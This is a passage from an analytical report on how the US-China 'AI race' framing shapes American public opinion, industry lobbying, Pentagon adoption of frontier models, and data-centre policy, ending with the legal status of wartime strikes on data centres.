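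RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from broader views of China. If so, talk of an AI race may link AI to an existing rivalry without making many people more hostile to China.

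Americans already thought highly of Chinese AI in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where 52% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46% said the same of America's. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults to compare the two countries directly. Of these, 36% put China ahead, 12% put the United States ahead, and a third were not sure. Much of the public is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, because the leading American models are some months ahead.

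### Leading China or having rules

Polls suggest that most Americans think US leadership in AI is important, though many hold this view only mildly. RAND asked 2,000 people to rate its importance from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the White House's view that the country must win. Pew found a similar majority of 77%, made up of 43% who called leadership extremely or very important and 34% who called it somewhat important. Another 22% called it not too or not at all important.

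The answers also vary by party and age. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said leadership in AI was extremely or very important. So did 56% of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26% of those under 30. The party gap may exist because Republicans adopted President Trump's view, or because the parties already differed over national power.

When pollsters ask people to choose between leading China and having stricter rules, most choose the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. But in a survey by the same firm a year earlier, majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China,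 survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stricter rules on AI and copyright.

These results suggest that mentioning China is not enough to make voters give up regulation. They are less useful for predicting what would happen in a real campaign, where voters would hear from both sides and might learn of a specific Chinese advance. People can also tell a pollster they would accept second place without facing any consequences.

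Americans show the same mix of worry and restraint about military AI. A February 2026 poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, found that 53% of adults were very concerned about other nations using military AI against the United States (ITIF, 2026). Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned. Yet only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them.

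*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to choose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. Respondents tended to prefer international rules to national ones, more strongly for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the race framing had persuaded people that military AI was a matter for each nation alone.

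### Companies that cite China

Companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. At a Senate hearing that year after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the message that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, the American Edge Project, which Zuckerberg's company funds, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead.

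Defence contractors made the same argument for more military spending, and Palantir and Scale AI won their Pentagon contracts while they were warning about China. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the Pentagon also wanted what they were selling. Transformer has a potential conflict of interest too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded think tanks that appear in Transformer's account of how Biden's China policy developed.

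OpenAI (2025) made the fullest use of the argument in a submission to the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China. OpenAI cited competition with China in support of requests in five areas:

- **State laws.** OpenAI wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to get protection from state rules on frontier model security. It argued that China would benefit from such rules because states could enforce them more easily against American companies.
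- **Copyright.** It wanted American developers to remain free to train models on copyrighted work. If only Chinese developers could use such data, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
- **Exports.** It wanted strict controls on China to continue, but also fewer limits on sales to other countries.
- **Data centres.** It asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees, and suggested a national security waiver from environmental review.
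- **Government contracts.** It asked for faster approval of AI tools and faster security clearances for AI companies, and for money to develop custom models trained on classified data.

Google and Anthropic also used national security arguments in their submissions, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google wrote of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

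OpenAI's argument supports some of these requests better than others. A company cannot build a model for classified work without clearances, so that request has a clear connection to national security. The copyright request has a weaker connection, because China's access to data does not depend on American courts, and a government worried about China could let developers use copyrighted work while still making them pay for it. OpenAI would gain from free use of the material even if China had no AI industry.

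In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time about electricity. It said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added only 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". It asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, tax credits extended to AI data centres, and faster permits. The phrase recalls the Cold War's "missile gap", which turned out not to exist, but the difference in added generating capacity is real. The figures don't show how much of the extra power AI needs or who should pay for it.

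### Sincere belief and convenient argument

A company can profit from an argument and still believe it. Transformer criticises the industry but accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Amodei, whom it counts among the people who spread the idea of a race, has argued for chip controls that others in the industry oppose.

Biden's officials also seem to have been sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios report that the president's senior officials always came back to China in background conversations. They had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but told the reporters that every move was meant to keep China from winning. Background conversations are better evidence of belief than speeches, although officials who brief reporters still hope to influence the coverage.

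Biden's chip controls are the strongest case of race thinking affecting policy. The NSCAI had called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment the year before. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, one of whom, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSCAI. So people who believed in the race were able to act on that belief. But they may have reached it by studying China's plans and its dependence on foreign chips, and then used the language of a race to describe what they had concluded.

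The Trump administration then used the same framing to justify allowing some chip sales. So the framing does not determine which policy a government chooses, although it may rule out some options, such as deciding that leadership in AI is not worth pursuing.

It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. OpenAI opened its March submission by quoting an executive order in which Trump had already made "global dominance" in AI the country's policy. The Action Plan that followed promised fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and quicker government purchasing, much as OpenAI had asked. The company may have persuaded the administration, or it may have phrased its existing wishes in words it knew the administration liked.

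Of the three claims, the best supported is that people use the race framing to justify policies they already wanted. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI before DeepSeek's success gave his AI adviser a new argument for doing so. Technology companies opposed regulation in both 2018 and 2025, citing China each time. Some evidence suggests that race thinking shaped chip policy, but none of it separates the effect of the language from the effect of the beliefs behind it. The evidence that the framing changes public opinion is weaker still. People become more willing to build AI weapons if a rival has them, but none of these studies compared people who heard about a race with people who did not.

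The race framing can affect policy even when it is only a justification. If Samm Sacks is right that people in Washington can get things done by attaching the word "China" to them, the framing may help pass a policy that would otherwise have failed. Testing this would require evidence about officials.

### An experiment on officials

Researchers have studied policymakers much less than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and that survey covered local officials, who have no say over military purchases.

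In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some received a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information or only a description of the think tank. Compared with the description alone, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true in both parties. The experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance, so it doesn't show whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

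National security professionals may also be more cautious than the critics expect. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Respondents leaned towards caution when weighing speed against safety, and most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the survey. Even if the sample is representative, people's private preferences may differ from what they approve at work, where a superior may demand speed.

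An experiment could test this by giving officials a realistic decision. Pentagon buyers, congressional staff and White House advisers would all read about the same AI system, which would save analysts time but has failed one reliability test, and choose whether to deploy it, delay it or pay for more testing. Some would read that the United States is in a race with China, others that the system would make the office more efficient, and others that unreliable military AI endangers every country. Separately, the researchers would vary whether China already had a similar system or was two years behind.

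If the race wording made officials more willing to deploy the system with the facts unchanged, the critics would have evidence that the framing affects decisions. If only the facts about China affected their willingness, the defenders would have a good case that officials are responding to the rivalry itself. Such a study is feasible, because Michal Smetana of Charles University in Prague and his co-authors have run a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees in policy roles, varying how much public support a nuclear strike had.

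Officials who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so researchers would also need records of real decisions. Early drafts and dated memos could show whether an agency had chosen a policy before anyone mentioned China, and whether mentioning China then persuaded someone to stop blocking it.

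## How fast the US military has adopted frontier AI, and why

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 sets out both his reasons and the orders he based on them, so it helps show how race language affects policy. Over the following eleven months, the Pentagon quickly signed up suppliers of frontier models, used at least one model in a war, and asked Congress for a very large increase in drone spending, which it has not received. Race language explains some of these developments better than others.

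### From a slogan to a deadline

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) starts from an executive order that makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. He reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that speed therefore wins, and that the Pentagon must measure speed. The memorandum turns the goal of dominance into a set of deadlines and names the offices responsible for meeting them.

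Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents to help with battle management, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
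- **Ender's Foundry** builds AI simulations of combat.
- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, and Hegseth describes it only vaguely.
- **GenAI.mil** gives staff access to commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

The rules he attached to these projects may matter more than the projects. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, to arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He also made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. Accreditation for classified work can take more than 12 months, as Graylin notes, so the Pentagon can hardly meet the deadline on classified networks without shortening or skipping parts of that process.

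Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting, hiring and data sharing, and he wants officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". In securitisation theory's terms, this board is the exceptional measure. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards are its own policies rather than statutes, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. On a literal reading, the board could waive parts of that directive, although Hegseth does not mention it.

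He also tied funding to adoption. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a budget review, which gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps. Measuring the effect on missions could correct for this, since an unreliable model ought to score badly, but usage is much easier to measure.

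### Getting the models to the troops

Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to reach all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian personnel, at every classification level. By May, the Pentagon claimed that people used it to cut many tasks "from months to days", according to ABC7's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. That claim is hard to assess without knowing which tasks it covers and whether anyone checked the work.

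On 1 May, less than four months after the memorandum, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Anthropic, by then in open dispute with the Pentagon, was not on the list. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for classified networks. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026), the AI is meant to combine data, improve soldiers' decisions and help soldiers understand what is happening around them.

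The eight agreements may not all have given the military new capabilities. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and ABC7 reported that it was unclear whether the agreements changed much for them. Nvidia and Reflection were new to such work. Both make open models, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has called it a priority to have an "American alternative" to China's open models. Competition with China was an explicit reason for choosing them.

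In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill would also create a programme to track and fix AI failures across the Pentagon.

### Venezuela and Iran

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how American forces used a frontier model to process targets in Iran. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Maven has been in development since 2017, and for most of that time it used computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images. The Pentagon recently added frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude.

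An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that older computer vision software had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

These figures come from one official, and they measure speed rather than accuracy. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day, while Maven managed about three times that number, 1,000 a day, even without Claude. The figures therefore do not show that the armed forces needed a frontier model to sustain the campaign, though commanders may have benefited from a longer list to choose from or needed the extra capacity on the busiest days. Steckler adds that faster targeting has not brought strategic success, and compares the target count to the counts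 of sorties and bombs in Vietnam.

Steckler writes that Claude "reportedly" played a role in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, but that how it was used remains unclear. Any of the military uses of Claude that Amodei listed in February could have supported the raid. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January, six days before Hegseth signed the memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have caused any use of Claude in the raid.

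Steckler judges that the American military mostly uses AI for narrow tasks that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. That is significant militarisation, but it is far from the reinvention of warfare that Hegseth wants.

### A command for drones

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers normally held by a branch such as the Army or Navy. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

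The team's leaders set their deadlines in a 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

A new command of this kind needs a law, and Congress may not pass one. The Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar command in its defence bill in June, months before Hegseth's speech, but the House committee's bill had no matching provision, according to Federal Budget IQ. By December, support in the defence bill looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The team's memo offers a fallback in which Hegseth delegates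 powers he already has, so AutoWarCom could begin in a weaker form without Congress.

Some critics think a new headquarters would slow the military down. In *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, a Common Dreams article about the Senate's version, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says the headquarters would duplicate existing work. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that it would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". His objection resembles Frazier's warning about a military-AI complex, except that the organisation with an interest in more spending would be part of the military.

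AutoWarCom is poor evidence about frontier AI adoption, however, because buying more drones today does not mean using more frontier AI. According to Steckler, the vast majority of unmanned systems in the Russia-Ukraine war are far from autonomous, and all of them need at least one human pilot. Small drones cannot carry the computers, batteries and sensors that more capable models require. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Frontier models may eventually help coordinate large groups of drones.

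### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress has approved

The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $350 billion in "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of this under "next generation technology and autonomy":

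| Programme | Request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | Lessons from recent conflicts |
| AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Lasting strategic advantage and efficiency |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Details classified |
| More money for the Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Staying ahead of adversaries |

More than half of the drone money would go to logistics ($13.5 billion) and defences against enemy drones ($14.4 billion). Another $1 billion from the ordinary budget brought the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone programme, to $54.6 billion. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so the request was about 240 times as large.

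Congress had approved none of this by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that the House and the committees working on the defence bills had backed the $1 billion by September, but not the $53.6 billion. The Senate committee's defence bill would limit the group's funds until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws require. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion for the group, part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

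The rest depended on a reconciliation bill that will probably not pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). On 5 December, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this route had probably failed and said the administration was looking at "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that AutoWarCom's start-up money was to come from the same bill.

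A reconciliation law passed in 2025 provided about $152 billion for defence, and Hegseth named it in the January memorandum as a source of funds for speeding up AI. The Pentagon could therefore give people access to frontier models while its much larger drone plans still depended on Congress.

### Ukraine explains the drones better than the race does

The justifications for the budget request suggest that the military is adopting drones and frontier models for different reasons. Officials have mostly justified the drones by citing changes on the battlefield. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Hegseth presented AutoWarCom as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt.

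Cost and performance support this explanation, because they would give a defence ministry good reason to want AI-guided drones even without an AI race. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 study which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%.

The drone effort also began well before the January memorandum. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposed command followed years of debate about how to centralise drone operations. MeriTalk describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as essentially the successor to Replicator, a Biden-era drone programme.

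Rivalry with China still played a part, because Biden's officials launched Replicator in 2023 in response to China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. More recently, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited both "increasingly aligned adversaries" and the military's slowness to learn from modern battlefields. But planning for a possible war with China is enough to explain an interest in cheap drones, even without a belief in a race for AI dominance.

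### Why the Pentagon wants frontier models

The war in Ukraine showed the value of other military technology, but by January 2026 no war had shown that an army with the newest language model beats one with last year's. In arguing for frontier models, Hegseth relied much more openly on the idea of a race.

The main alternative explanation is that the models were getting better. Hegseth argued that they were improving every day and that the Pentagon could not work with ones that were "months or years old". The Astra models' success on Zero Energy has since shown he was largely right about cyber operations. Rapid improvement gives any armed force a reason to want the latest model, but it does not explain why Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. A buyer who cared only about quality would want to know that the new model worked.

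Low cost probably sped up adoption too. Developers had already built their models for civilian customers, so the Pentagon could try several without paying to develop them.

The companies were also keen to sell. OpenAI had asked the White House for faster approval of AI tools ten months before Hegseth ordered it. Google signed its classified agreement in late April despite protests from some of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Suppliers also have close access to Hegseth. Vincent reports that Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, was a special guest at Hegseth's September speech. Luckey and Elon Musk will help direct a new Pentagon project on the future of warfare. This evidence shows that companies had opportunities to influence the policy, but not that they wrote it.

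The timing suggests that the armed forces were already adopting frontier models when Hegseth's memorandum declared that "speed wins", and that the memorandum accelerated the process. Given how long accreditation takes, any use of Claude in the Maduro raid probably depended on decisions made well before January. Security framing may still have had a broader effect, since Biden's 2024 memorandum, also a national security document, had already pushed agencies in the same direction.

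Other armed forces have also moved quickly. The Chinese military, for example, requested DeepSeek-based tools in 2025. Armies may adopt AI models once they are good and cheap enough, however their leaders describe the competition, but rivalry could also explain China's requests because China is the other party to the supposed race. American allies would provide a better test. If British or Japanese forces put new American models on their classified networks as quickly as the Pentagon does, with less talk of a race, such talk probably has little effect on the speed of adoption.

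Hegseth's wartime language may also have less effect than he or his critics suppose. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI programme said the Army's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". Steckler expects such obstacles to persist in peacetime or a limited war, and thinks only a total war with a rival such as China would remove most of them.

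The framing therefore explains the terms on which the Pentagon is adopting frontier models better than it explains the adoption itself. Better models and eager suppliers would probably have brought AI onto classified networks anyway, but they do not explain why a board can waive testing rules, or the instruction to treat risks as if the country were at war.

Records of the Barrier Removal Board's decisions would show how much those terms matter. If the board has mostly removed duplicate paperwork, such as a second security review of software another office has already approved, Hegseth has a good case that he was fixing a slow bureaucracy. If it has waived reliability tests for systems that help choose targets, and officials justified this by citing China's progress rather than a commander's urgent need, critics would have strong evidence that the race framing leads the military to use AI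 before it is ready.

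## Data centres, chips and investment as national security assets

Frontier models run in data centres, which need advanced chips and large amounts of electricity and money. The US government now treats all of these as national security matters, so the race framing affects decisions about land use, power lines and investment as well as military purchasing.

There is a good argument for treating computing power as a national security asset. It is scarce, and the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that buying a large amount often requires a long contract with a big cloud provider, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The same servers can work for a bank or a military planner, so extra capacity helps both. A state without its own computing power also depends on those that have it. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House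 study, gives an example of how such dependence works. In February 2025, during negotiations over minerals, the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the satellite internet service Starlink. European governments fear similar pressure because three American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud storage market.

The argument from dependence is stronger for Europe than for the United States, which already has most of the world's AI computing power. American policy mostly aims to keep that lead, which a shortage of electricity could reduce.

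### Land, permits and emergency powers

President Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) on 23 July, the day the White House released the Action Plan. The order offers large AI data centres financial support, possibly including loans, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy what they produce. It also directs agencies to find ways to exempt them from environmental review, and directs the Secretary of Defense to lease suitable land on military bases. Much of this resembles what OpenAI had requested four months earlier.

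National security is a reason for the order, but it does little to decide which data centres benefit. A project can qualify by protecting national security. However, the order covers only data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and any project that adds that much qualifies anyway. The security test could matter more for suppliers, such as a small transformer factory.

The U.S. Army began leasing land for data centres in 2026. In March, it chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data centre company CyrusOne to negotiate for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* explains that the companies would pay for and run the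 buildings, and the Army would get access to computing power in return. In November, the Army invited proposals for nine bases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the leases would last 25 years and that the Army will reject any data centre that comes without a power plant. The Energy Department is also opening federal land, according to Lyons-Burt (2026), in *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch*.

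To get more electricity, Trump signed five determinations on 20 April 2026 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer money to industries that national defence needs. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) declares transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment "essential to the national defense". *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) does the same for large energy projects, including acquiring sites and getting permits. Both let the Energy Department buy what it needs or finance production, and waive the Act's usual conditions for doing so. This fits securitisation theory's idea of an exceptional measure, though a limited one. The law firm Foley points out in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* that the determinations do not directly require companies to do anything.

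Neither text mentions AI or data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was under pressure over rising fuel and electricity prices, and other determinations in the set cover coal and petroleum. A stronger grid will benefit homes and hospitals as well as data centres. The determinations are therefore better evidence of how broadly "national defence" can be interpreted than of a policy for AI. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of defence. In October, the Energy Department began using Defense Production Act money for the grid as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*), so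 security money was replacing funds from an ordinary public works programme.

### Private money and the Genesis Mission

The government does not need to pay for most of the computing power it wants. In the January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were putting into American AI. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These add up to as much as $740 billion, about 16 times the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for AI computing. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Strategic Capital Initiative, which the Army began in February to bring private equity and investment banks into defence infrastructure.

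Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. For the mission, the Energy Department is building the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers at the government's national laboratories with scientific data and AI models. Hegseth's memorandum commits the Pentagon to supporting the platform and using it for military development. Scientists and weapons developers will therefore share the platform, which makes it hard to say how much of the mission is military.

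Relying on private money also exposes the Pentagon to the market. Bego cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that the main AI companies would have to close a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. Military contracts are far too small to fill that gap. Bego worries that governments may come to see these companies as too important to fail and take over some of the spending. This has not happened on any large scale, and presenting a project as patriotic does not guarantee its funding. Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that its backers presented as a way to keep America ahead, appeared dormant when Bego wrote in April.

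### Who comes first in an emergency

The Action Plan aims to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (Defense One, 2025), which would let the military use commercial computing ahead of other customers. A hospital or bank that rents the same servers might then have to wait. The length of the wait would depend on rules the plan leaves for later, such as who declares the emergency and whether essential civilian services keep a minimum share of computing capacity.

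The Army's leases apply the same idea to electricity. According to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026), developers must be able to keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

Emergency powers can also work against data centres. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October the US government allowed an electricity distributor to move very large customers onto back-up power to prevent blackouts. Data centres may also compete with the defence industry for electricity. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) examines PJM, an electricity market serving 13 states and Washington, DC. The region has 55% of America's titanium capacity and half its aluminium capacity, and companies plan to add data centres there that would need 48.5 gigawatts,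 roughly 30% of the region's peak summer demand in 2025. In a long war, weapons factories might need that power, and a government that treated every data centre as a security asset would still have to choose which to supply.

### Secrecy and local objection

Some of the new infrastructure will be secret. The January memorandum has classified annexes with their own projects, and Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* describes plans for high-security data centres for classified work. This is not much of a change, because classified work has always needed protected buildings. It would be a bigger change if commercial data centres began withholding information from their neighbours because they had a military customer. Protesters already complain that developers disclose too little, but ordinary commercial secrecy could explain that.

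Local opposition to data centres has persisted despite the security argument. In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up sharply since the spring, and people under 30 were the most opposed. Less than three months after Trump's determinations, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. She said in her order that the pause would protect residents from paying for power lines to serve demand that might never arrive.

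This is a reasonable fear. PJM pays power suppliers up to three years ahead to be available, so it has to forecast demand. Its independent monitor calculated that without data centres, revenue from the auction for 2027/28 would have been $6.5 billion, or about 40%, lower. Data centres not yet operating accounted for nearly all of the difference. The calculation largely holds supply fixed, so it does not prove that data centres alone raised the price.

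People who object to a data centre may have less influence when it is built on military land. The Army chooses the developer, and its Corps of Engineers negotiates the lease and supplies expertise for the environmental review. Some sites are within half a mile of homes. If the Army goes ahead with projects that nearby towns oppose, while similar projects on private land fail, that will be good evidence that the national security label weakens local control.

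### When a data centre is a lawful target

Data centres also risk being attacked in wartime, as happened in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but accounts differ on how. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists it among those struck by drones or missiles, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. SMEX reports that later attacks in March and April did further damage in Bahrain and that Amazon expected full repairs to take months.

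Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Banking and payment services went down. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that at the end of March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Palantir and other American companies as future targets. SMEX also cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

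Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a building only if it is a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that a data centre running military AI or storing military intelligence would usually meet both conditions. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. Past use of the building to train a military model would not be enough either. If in doubt, an attacker must presume the building is civilian.

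No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the Gulf sites. The Pentagon normally requires cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, which makes sensitive American military use less likely. Iranian state television said the attack was meant to "identify" the data centres' military role, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before firing. In *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (Euronews, 2026), Vincent Boulanin, an expert on military AI, said the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. He is probably right, although secret military use would change that conclusion.

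If a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians, the whole building can become a military objective. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to civilian servers inside the building. The United States and Israel do not, at least when an attacker could not hit the military servers alone. The American position therefore makes it easier for an enemy to justify bombing an American company's data centre. An interruption to online banking would not normally count under either approach unless it led to physical harm.

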